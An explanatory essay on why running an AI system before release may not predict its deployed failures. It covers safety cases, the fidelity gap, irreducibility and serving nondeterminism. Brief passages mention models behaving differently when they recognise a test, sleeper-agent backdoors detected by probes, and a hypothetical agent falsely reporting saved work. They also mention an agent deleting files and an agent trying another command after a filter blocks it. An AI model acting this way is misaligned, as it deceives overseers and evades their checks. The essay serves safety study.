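# Predicting an AI system's failures by running it, and why tests differ from deployment

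## What it means to predict an AI system by running it

Before a company releases an AI system, it needs some idea of what the system will do once people use it. Engineers can often calculate the load a bridge will bear from the strength of its steel, before anyone drives across. Developers of large language models rely far more on running the model. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers give it trial inputs, read its outputs and infer how it will behave later. Simulation here means running the model itself under conditions meant to resemble its future use, to learn how it will behave then. Deployment is the real use, whether by the public or by staff inside the company that built the model.

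Suppose a company is about to give its engineers a coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and memory and carries out its actions. An engineer types a request, such as repairing a failing test. The model replies with a tool call, which is a command to read a file, run a program or fetch a page. The scaffold executes the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished. The full sequence of messages, actions and results is called a trajectory. The company has already run the agent on thousands of practice tasks and wants to use those runs to predict how it will perform in the engineers' first month of using it.

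Something close to this happened at OpenAI. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that a few staff were using a model built for long tasks when it began to misbehave in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and then restored limited use.

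### Hazards, and the claim to have found them all

Safety engineers had terms for such cases long before language models. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of safety analysis, defines a loss as damage to anything a system's stakeholders value, and a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. In its example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether anybody dies also depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city, which the designers don't control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the broader definition in an international guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, where a hazard is any potential source of harm. For AI systems, it is convenient to define a hazard as a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. The coding agent sending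 private files outside the company is a hazard, while its misreading of an instruction may be the cause of a hazard but is not itself one.

In the version of hazard analysis that Leveson and Thomas teach, analysts list the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of controllers and feedback loops, ask how each control action could lead to a loss, and write scenarios that explain why that might happen. They can do all of this without running the system. For example, an analyst could ask when a delete command from the coding agent would be unsafe, answer "when the folder holds the only copy", and then write a scenario in which the agent relies on an out-of-date list of files.

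The results are used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and AI developers have recently adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the argument, the evidence, the objective (that the system is "safe enough") and the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). For the coding agent, the scope might be this version of the model, these tools and this company's engineers. If the company adds a tool that can send email, the argument no longer covers the system.

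A safety case must include a completeness claim, which is the claim that its authors have identified every hazard that matters. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, requires assurance to establish that the hazard analysis was done "completely and effectively" and that all hazards are on record. This matters because engineers design safeguards for the hazards on their list, so a hazard missing from the list may have no safeguard.

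It is less clear how certain the claim has to be. Rushby asks for a justification so thorough that no new information could overturn it, but concedes that in practice this means no information that anyone can imagine. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that evidence makes their claims probable without proving them. Feakins and colleagues consider it unclear at present which hazardous events developers of the most capable AI models should be identifying. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, but leaves the claim that the model is safe overall outside its scope.

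### Predicting from theory and predicting by running

Predicting a system's behavior from theory means deriving it from a description of the system's parts and the rules they follow, without running the system. The simplest example is calculating a system's weight by adding up the weights of its parts. According to Leveson and Thomas, this kind of reasoning works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole, there are no feedback loops among them, and the analyst can examine their interactions one pair at a time.

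Systems with a lot of software often break these conditions. One of the handbook's examples concerns car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No component had failed. But somebody who considered how the device would behave on a moving ferry could have predicted the problem without running the system, so a failure that nobody predicted from theory may still have been predictable.

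A language model's parts are its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has set. The developer has every weight on file, and each step of arithmetic is simple. But nobody can yet work out from the weights whether the coding agent will delete an engineer's folder, though partial theories exist. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between empirical evidence, which comes from observing behaviour in tests, mechanistic evidence, which explains the behaviour, and data gathered in the field. Its survey lists six core references for mechanistic evidence and more than twenty for empirical evidence, which suggests that more work has gone into testing behaviour than explaining it.

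Predicting a model's behavior by running it doesn't require a theory of that behavior. A developer can count how often an agent deletes folders without understanding why it does. However, the count applies only to the conditions under which the agent ran.

### What one run depends on

Four things determine how a run of the coding agent turns out: the model's weights, the text it receives, chance, and the replies of users and tools. The text includes the scaffold's instructions, the engineer's request, the files the model has opened and everything earlier in the session. Chance plays a part because at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random, so the same weights and text can produce different trajectories.

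These replies make an agent much harder to test than a program that answers one question and stops. Each reply becomes part of the text the model reads next, and the model then chooses which tool to call. The tester cannot write out all the inputs in advance, because some arise only during the run and depend on the state of files, servers and people outside the model.

A tester must either connect the agent to real tools or supply substitutes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the financial company Nubank combines the two when it simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before customers meet them. Tools that only look things up may stay live, while tools that change something return invented replies in the correct format. This method runs a hundred trajectories in under ten minutes and has caught real faults, including failed tool calls. It does not test how the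 real systems behind the tools respond, how long they take, or what lasting changes the agent's actions would make.

### Two rates and the gap between them

Write D_test for the conditions of the test: the mix of requests, files, user replies and tool results that the agent meets there, and how often each occurs. Write D_dep for the same mix in deployment. For a given kind of failure, R_test is the share of runs that would contain it if the test went on indefinitely under D_test, and R_dep is the corresponding share under D_dep. The fidelity gap is the difference that comes from the difference in conditions:

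fidelity gap = R_dep − R_test

Suppose the coding agent sometimes deletes files it was not supposed to touch. It does this in one of every 1,000 ordinary sessions. When a tool times out, the agent tends to repeat commands in the wrong folder, and the rate rises to one in 20. A tenth of deployment sessions include a time-out, but no test sessions do, because the substitute tools always respond.

The company makes 100,000 test runs and sees about 100 failures, a rate of 0.1%. Chance would seldom push the count below 80 or above 120, so this is a good measurement of R_test. In 100,000 real sessions, the 90,000 without a time-out produce about 90 failures and the 10,000 with one produce about 500. The total is about 590 failures, or 0.59%, nearly six times the test rate. Making a million test runs would narrow the margin of error around 0.1% but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.59%.

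A test can also produce failures that don't occur in deployment. Leveson and Thomas report that the pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz often broke, although the same production parts did not break in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left out the dip. Pilots who were waiting for it braked longer and harder, which broke the pedals.

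A gap of zero doesn't show that a test is faithful either. Suppose the company gives the coding agent harder practice tasks, and the agent wrongly deletes files in 0.59% of runs even though every tool answers. R_test then equals R_dep exactly, but the test still never produces the time-outs behind 500 of the 590 real failures. The rates match only because the harder tasks happen to offset the missing time-outs, so fixing just one of these errors would bring the gap back. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with new models and compared predicted with observed rates. They found that errors from the test environment and errors from the mix of conversations can partly cancel.

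OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes several other reasons conventional tests can misestimate failure rates. Test writers may not think of every situation that provokes a failure, so D_test can omit parts of D_dep. They also tend to pick cases where they expect trouble, which helps to find failures but distorts estimates of how common they are. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This is another difference between D_test and D_dep, because the test's text contains a clue that it is a test, which text from real use lacks.

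### The argument against relying on simulation

The doubt about simulation can be set out in four numbered steps, the last of which is strictly a conclusion:

1. Some failures of an AI system can be predicted only by running the system.
2. A run predicts deployment only if it reproduces what matters there.
3. For general-purpose models, which people can put to almost any use, nobody can reproduce this fully.
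4. So simulation alone cannot support a completeness claim.

The argument depends mainly on Steps 2 and 3. Step 1 rules out the possibility that engineers could find by analysis whatever simulation misses. If they could, the shortcomings of simulation would matter much less to the safety case as a whole.

Premise 1 is in dispute. Philosophers call a system-level property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulation, and whether an AI system's failures are weakly emergent is an open question. Leveson and Thomas say that their method can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only in operation. They are describing their own method, but the example of the coding agent partly supports them. An analyst can list "deletes the only copy of a file" as a hazard without running the agent, but can't work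 out that way whether it will happen once in a thousand sessions or once in a million. Premise 1 therefore looks stronger for the rate of a hazard than for its existence.

Hardly anyone denies premise 2 in principle. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, accept that tests of whether a model follows its intended goals depend on simulations realistic enough for the behaviour to carry over. For conventional software, Rushby regards test evidence as defeated if the tests did not use exactly the same software that is deployed. The hard part is deciding "what matters". A time-out matters to the coding agent and the name of the office printer presumably does not, but deciding this in advance for every feature of deployment would take some of the theory that is missing according to premise 1.

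OpenAI's publications differ on premise 3. In its account of its long-running model, the company states that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use. Williams and colleagues, who also work there, are more hopeful. They attribute many of their largest errors to engineering limitations that they could probably fix, and they expect full coverage "in the limit of infinite data". However, they acknowledge a dilemma with tools. Rebuilding the exact state of outside systems may be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A defender of simulation may also reply that "fully" is too strict a standard, and that a safety case needs only a close enough copy.

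Step 4 draws less opposition as a practical conclusion. OpenAI presents its simulation method as an addition to red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke failures) and other targeted checks. Feakins and colleagues go further and object to basing a safety case on tests at release at all. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes stayed in the air.

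Step 4 may not follow from the premises. A completeness claim is about which hazards exist, whereas R_test and R_dep measure how often failures occur. A test could get every rate wrong and still reveal every hazard, since a hazard only has to be seen once to be listed. A condition that D_test omits altogether does damage the completeness claim. Suppose the coding agent told engineers that it had saved work it had lost, but only after a time-out. If the substitute tools used in testing always answer, no number of test runs would reveal this failure. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can know that their test conditions omit nothing of this kind.

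## Whether some failures can be predicted only by simulation

Long before large language models existed, philosophers and computer scientists debated whether some behaviour can be found only by running the system. Their examples were mostly grids of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Anyone can know such a rule completely, so any difficulty in predicting the outcome can't come from missing information about the parts. The same question arises for a language model, whose developer has all of its weights.

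### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau introduced the term weak emergence in the 1990s. His paper *Weak Emergence* (1997) describes a system of small parts and a rule for how each part changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and checking whether the property appears. The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters or leaves the system later and, if the rule involves chance, the result of each chance event.

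Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a large grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, when it fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find this out was to run the pattern.

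The definition fits the coding agent fairly well. The rule is the arithmetic determined by the weights, and the external conditions are the engineer's request, the tools' replies and the random draws of tokens. Given all of these, a run would reproduce the trajectory exactly. But before release, the developer doesn't know what requests and tool replies the agent will receive. So a failure can be unpredictable because the developer lacks this information, even if it isn't weakly emergent.

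It is hard to prove that a property is weakly emergent, because the definition depends on which derivations exist, including ones nobody has found. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau imagines a new Newton who discovers a shortcut. The discovery would correct people's beliefs about which properties are weakly emergent without changing which ones are. Bedau also allows for degrees of weak emergence, including a weaker kind in which a shortcut exists in principle but people must simulate in practice. This weaker kind is enough for an engineer's purposes, because a derivation doesn't help a company that can't carry it out before launch.

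### Computational irreducibility and a worked example

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome takes much less computation than carrying it out. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he argues that a shortcut needs a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. Some systems can act as universal computers, which can carry out any computation given the right starting state. No predictor can be more sophisticated than that, so in general there is no shortcut for these systems. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram writes that prediction takes "almost as many steps" as the system itself.

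The outcomes of many processes can be calculated without simulating every step. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of a bacterium whose descendants all divide in two every generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, which is more than a million for 20 generations. Doubling the total each generation takes 20 steps, and the formula 2ⁿ gives the final total without calculating the generations in between.

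No such formula is apparent for some cellular automata, the family of systems to which the Game of Life belongs. The simplest have a single row of cells, each either black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, which makes eight possible cases. This is the automaton called rule 30:

| Left, middle and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
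|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell next | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name follows the convention of reading the bottom line as a binary number (Zwirn 2023, *Explaining Emergence*). There are 256 ways to fill in the line, so there are 256 rules of this kind.

Start with one black cell in a white row. At the first step, the cell to its left sees 001, the black cell itself sees 010, and the cell to its right sees 100. All three become black. At the second step, the five cells that could be black see 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table turns them into 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Two more steps give these rows:

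| Step | Row | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |

According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, the middle cell continues 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Finding its colour after n steps by running the rule takes roughly n² cell updates. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered money to anyone who could settle the then-open question of whether any method needs less than about n units of effort.

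The colour of the fourth cell from the left can be predicted without simulating every step. From step 2 onward, every row begins 1, 1, 0. The fourth cell's next colour depends on the current colours of the second, third and fourth cells, which are either 100 or 101. The table turns 100 into 1 and 101 into 0, so the fourth cell changes colour at every step. It is white at even steps, and therefore white after a million steps. In *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006), Eric Rowland reports that the diagonals on the left side of the pattern all repeat eventually. The same rule and starting row thus allow a shortcut for one question but, as far as anyone knew in 2019, not for another. A claim that a system is irreducible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the question.

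### What has been conjectured and what has been proved

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that irreducibility is common in nature and that most physical questions may have no shortcut. Very few systems have been proved irreducible. The best-known is rule 110, a universal computer. On that basis, Israeli and Goldenfeld call it the only one of the 256 rules proved irreducible, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

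Under Zwirn's formal definition, a process is irreducible only if every way of computing its nth state passes through something close to each earlier state. He thinks several processes, including rule 110, probably meet this standard, but writes that nobody has yet proved it for any function.

The two positions are compatible because showing that a system is a universal computer proves something narrower than Zwirn requires. By the halting problem, no single algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. For rule 110, this means no single algorithm can predict what every starting row will lead to. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that there could still be many algorithms that each handle a broad class of starting rows correctly. He examines several definitions of irreducibility and concludes that they rule out only prediction for all cases, over unlimited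 time or with perfect precision. Weather forecasters make useful predictions without meeting any of those standards.

He argues against using irreducibility to explain emergence, as Bedau does. But Bedau had already conceded much of the point about statistics. He describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive. Every starting pattern soon collapses into a few fixed or blinking remnants. We can predict that a new pattern will collapse without running it, but we have to run it to find out exactly which remnants it will leave.

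But people learned that law by watching many patterns collapse. Bedau still counts the collapse as weakly emergent because nobody derived it from the rule. A developer who has run the agent through 100,000 tests is in a similar position. If the agent deleted folders at a steady rate, the developer can estimate from those runs how often it will do so in a new batch of similar sessions, without running that batch first.

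### Predicting coarse properties

Can anyone derive a broad property from the rule itself? Israeli and Goldenfeld, two physicists, tried this with all 256 rules by a method called coarse-graining. They divide a row into blocks, replace each block with a single coarse cell, and look for a rule that the coarse cells obey. Write f_A for one step of the original rule, f_B for one step of the coarse rule and C for the replacement of blocks by coarse cells. The method succeeds if, for every starting row a and every number of steps t,

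C(f_A^(T·t)(a)) = f_B^t(C(a))

where T is the number of original steps that one coarse step covers. In other words, running the original and then blurring it must give the same result as blurring the start and running the coarse rule.

Rule 146 makes patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which was black only if all three were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black the step before. Suppose the row contains a run of exactly five solid black blocks. The five coarse cells shrink to three, then one, then none. Each coarse step covers three original steps, so the run will be gone after nine original steps. The calculation leaves out all information about where single black cells fall.

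The method worked for 240 of the 256 rules. It failed for the other 16, including Rule 30, and the two physicists could not tell whether the cause was too little computing power or a deeper obstacle.

Their result for rule 110 matters most here because of its link to irreducibility. They found that rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so the sequence can appear only if it is there at the start. The colours of five cells depend on seven cells in the row above, and none of the 128 ways to colour those seven produces 01010. If each coarse cell records only whether a block of five cells is 01010, the coarse cells are all white after the first step and stay white.

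Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that an irreducible system can be predictable if one asks coarse enough questions, but their evidence is limited. They call the coarse behaviour of rule 110 trivial. Rule 146 has more interesting coarse behaviour, but it has not been proved irreducible. To build a better example, they have to run rules 110 and 128 side by side in one artificial system and then ignore rule 110. Still, even the trivial result has the form of a safety claim, because it shows that a particular pattern will never arise, whatever the starting row. No number of runs could show that for an infinite row.

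Coarse-graining can work even when it discards details that affect everything later in the process, provided those details never change the coarse description. For example, a coding agent that words its first message differently may go on to write an entirely different session, yet still leave the engineer's folder alone. If so, its rate of deletions may be much easier to predict than its exact text. However, changing a single token can also turn a safe command into a destructive one, and nobody has shown in general which of an agent's properties are stable under such small changes.

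### One input or all inputs

A language model generates each token with one forward pass, a fixed series of calculations through the model's layers. The size of the model and the length of the text determine how much computation a pass takes, so this can be known before the pass runs. The software adds the new token to the text, and the next pass works on the longer text. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes, and each depends on the tokens already generated, much as each row of a cellular automaton depends on the row above.

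This resemblance does not prove that generating text is irreducible, and for many questions it almost certainly isn't. Anyone can guess, without running it, how a capable model will answer when asked for the capital of France. For a long coding session, the obvious way to learn what the model will do on a given input is to run it. One run is enough if the process involves no randomness; otherwise, repeated runs can estimate the probability of each outcome.

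A safety case often depends on a harder question, which is whether any input makes the model do X. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, far too many to try. Wolfram's 1985 paper discusses the same kind of problem for automata, where the question is whether any starting row leads to a chosen string of cells. When the automaton is a universal computer, the problem is in general NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast way to find answers in every case would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Wolfram presumes that the only general method is to test essentially all the starting rows.

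Some questions about all inputs are easy to answer. In rule 30, the colour of a cell's left neighbour follows from the cell's own colour, its right neighbour's colour and the cell's next colour. Wolfram notes in his 2002 book that one can therefore choose any sequence of colours for the middle column and work leftwards to find a starting row that produces it. Finding a starting row is harder if only the cells to the right can be chosen. If rule 30 can be set up to imitate every logical formula, that search would be as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true.

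The main result for computer programs in general is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The proof shows that any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any program ever outputs "delete". To find out whether some program M stops, we could write a new program that runs M, discards its output, and outputs "delete" if M stops. The new program outputs "delete" exactly when M stops, so running the algorithm on it would tell us whether M stops.

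Rice's theorem rules out a single method for predicting the behaviour of all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as a language model. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A model that accepts a limited amount of text and computes with numbers of limited precision has a finite number of inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all, although in practice this would take too much computation. The theorem applies more naturally to an idealised agent with unlimited time and storage.

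*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from a common kind of unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It proves that deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output in a forbidden range is NP-complete for these networks. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no algorithm can decide this quickly for every such network. The result covers the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to check, and the same paper verifies several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each. Today's large language models have billions of weights and use kinds of layer that those networks lack.

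Checking whether an input causes a failure is much easier than finding one that does. A developer who is given an input that makes the agent delete a folder can confirm the hazard by running the agent on it. But failing to find such an input doesn't show that none exists.

### Other ways to predict a model's behaviour

The hardness results do not rule out methods that predict a particular model's typical behaviour without running it on every case of interest. Researchers have tried at least four such methods.

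The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to replace sampling with calculation. Its researchers try to estimate a network's average output from its weights and a description of its inputs, aiming to be at least as accurate as running the network with the same computing power. For example, if a single unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random draws would typically give an error of about 0.006, and halving that error would take four times as many draws. The calculation gets hard when thousands of units feed into one another, because their values are no longer independent. In early 2026 the group published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge for researchers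 who want to explain how such models work. These are far smaller than models with billions of parameters. If the approach did scale up, it might help most with failures too rare to find by sampling.

Probes are much closer to practical use. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing its output. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave when a particular cue appeared in the input. The probes almost perfectly distinguished inputs that would make a model misbehave from those that wouldn't. But activations exist only once the model has processed the input, so a probe still needs the input, even though it can work before the model generates a reply. It is also unclear whether failures that nobody planted would be as easy to detect.

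A third approach extrapolates from smaller models, which still have to be run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's average error on text from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also predicted the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. Both are coarse quantities, so their predictability fits what Israeli and Goldenfeld found for automata. The report also shows that trends can reverse. Earlier models had got worse as they grew on a task that tests whether a model judges a past decision by its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

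Finally, a developer could ask the model what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it to predict the same features of the first model's answers. The first model's predictions were better, which suggests that it had some access to facts about itself that its observed behaviour did not supply. The advantage held for simple tasks but not for more complex ones, such as predicting features of a longer story, though developers of agents would most like to predict longer outputs.

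Work from 2025 on whether models can predict their own behaviour is mixed. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices without ever describing the choices as risky. The models still called themselves risk-seeking when asked. Some models with a hidden cue for bad behaviour could also report that they had one, but could not by default state what it was. A developer might therefore learn that a hazard exists without knowing when it will occur. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald compared models' reports about sentences with the probabilities the same models assigned to those sentences. A model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Self-prediction also requires running the model, though on a question about the task instead of the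 task itself. It would save the most effort on long tasks, for which the evidence is weakest.

### What remains of the premise

No known theorem proves the strong form of premise 1, that some failures of language models can be predicted only by running the model. Irreducibility remains a conjecture for almost every system, and where a proof exists, it still allows shortcuts for some questions. Rice's theorem and the hardness result for neural networks rule out general methods, but they don't rule out analyzing a particular model. Running the model doesn't avoid the difficulty those results describe either, because searching all inputs takes just as long by testing as by analysis.

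A weaker version of the claim is well supported. At present, nobody can reliably predict from a large language model's weights what it will do over a long session, or how often it will fail across realistic sessions, without running that model or others like it. A better theory could overturn this claim. Like the original premise, it is stronger for how often a hazard occurs than for whether the hazard exists.

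Even with a better theory, predicting failures would require knowing the conditions of use. The Alignment Research Center's calculations require a description of the inputs, and a probe requires the inputs themselves. Someone who could derive the coding agent's failure rate from its weights would still have to know how often the tools time out.

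## What a run must copy: the model as it is actually served

A tester can have the exact weights that a company will deploy and still not have the system that people will use. Because computers round the results of arithmetic, and different hardware and software round differently, the same weights, input and random draws of tokens can produce different outputs. Companies also place other software and text between the weights and the user.

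For the coding agent, the differences can arise in eight layers:

| Layer | What can differ | Can a tester copy it? | What a difference mainly shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and batching | The order in which chips add numbers | Yes on private servers; hardly on a busy public service | Single outputs |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each number | Yes, with the right software and chips | Single outputs; rates too if the company compresses the weights |
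| Sampling settings | How software picks a token from the model's probabilities | Yes, if the company discloses them | Rates |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions to the model | Yes, until the company edits it | Rates |
| Routing | Which model or server answers | The company can; outsiders often can't see it | Rates |
| Filters | Which inputs and outputs other programs block | The company can; outsiders often can't see them | Rates |
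| Memory | What the model receives from earlier sessions | Only in part | Rates |
| Scaffold | The version and default settings of the agent's software | Yes, if the tester uses the public version | Rates |

### Why the same prompt can give different text

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when no token is chosen at random. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest one. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

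The cause starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. The same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but they do a huge number of such sums for every token.

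The order of addition can change from one request to the next because the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, depends on how many other people are using the server. When few requests are waiting, the software may split one long sum among several of the chip's cores to keep them busy, but when many are waiting, it can give each core a whole sum. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order changes because cores finish their work unpredictably, since the operations that produce a token give identical results when repeated on identical data.

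The effect is usually too small to matter, but it can decide between two tokens that are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another hardware configuration. Once two runs choose different words, each continues from a different text. The Feynman answers were identical for 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further splits followed.

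When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate trial with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a popular program for running models. Testers can thus remove batch effects, but only on servers they run themselves. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "fingerprint" that helps them notice changes to the system.

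### When small numerical differences change a rate

Many individual outputs can change without changing how often a model fails. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave three small models the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring marked 0.51% of the safety results as changed. After reading 63 doubtful cases, Kadadekar judged 17 to be real changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

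The direction of the changes is less clear. In one experiment, 28 of 31 changes were from refusal to compliance. In a larger comparison of 15 models, 159 changes were towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. So batching probably has a small effect on refusal rates, at least in small models, but it may not be neutral for every model.

Yuan and colleagues tested twelve configurations that varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The contest has only 30 problems, so a model with even odds on each would vary by about 9 points through chance alone. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. These results look much more like individual answers switching between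 right and wrong than like a change in ability.

Quantization compresses a model's weights into fewer bits. Kadadekar reports that in companion studies it affected behaviour much more than batching did. A tester who runs the full-precision weights when the company will serve compressed ones may measure the wrong failure rate.

### Sampling settings and hidden defaults

Sampling settings act directly on probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a session the coding agent's model gives a safe command a probability of 99.5% and a destructive one 0.5%, treating each command as a single token. At temperature 1 the software picks the destructive command once in 200 times. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them:

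0.005² / (0.005² + 0.995²) ≈ 0.000025

That is about once in 40,000 times. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.99 would remove the destructive command, while 0.999 would keep it. If the test and the deployed agent used different thresholds, a failure that is rare in one could be impossible in the other.

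Testers may change a setting without knowing it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on five programs for serving models and on a reference program, all at temperature zero and with one request at a time. One model solved 78.47% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.87% on a program called Ollama.

Two of Ollama's defaults accounted for much of the gap. It added a token to the start of the prompt, and it penalised repeated tokens. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty, which is harmful in long calculations, raised it by 11.67. The choice of program also changed the same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) by 8.9 points. No single numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

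### Prompts, routing, filters, memory and scaffold

The system prompt is easy to copy, but a company can change it at any time, and even one sentence can affect the model's performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a change to Claude Code, its coding agent, in April 2026. A new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for weeks and seen no decline. While investigating user complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and withdrew the instruction after four days.

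Routing makes the deployed system a mixture. If a share q of sessions goes to a second model, the overall failure rate is

R = (1 − q)R₁ + qR₂

where R₁ and R₂ are the two models' rates. Suppose the agent's usual model wrongly deletes files in 0.1% of sessions and a cheaper stand-in does so in 1%. Sending a tenth of sessions to the stand-in nearly doubles the overall rate, to 0.19%. Testing only the usual model would miss this. Pape and colleagues advise testers who use a routing service to record which model answered each request, where the service discloses it, and otherwise to treat their results as valid only for that time.

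Filters can make failures rarer in deployment than in a test. If a filter blocked nine in ten deletion commands, a test without it would overstate completed deletions tenfold, assuming the agent gives up when blocked. An agent that tries a different command instead may cause a failure that no test of the model alone would show.

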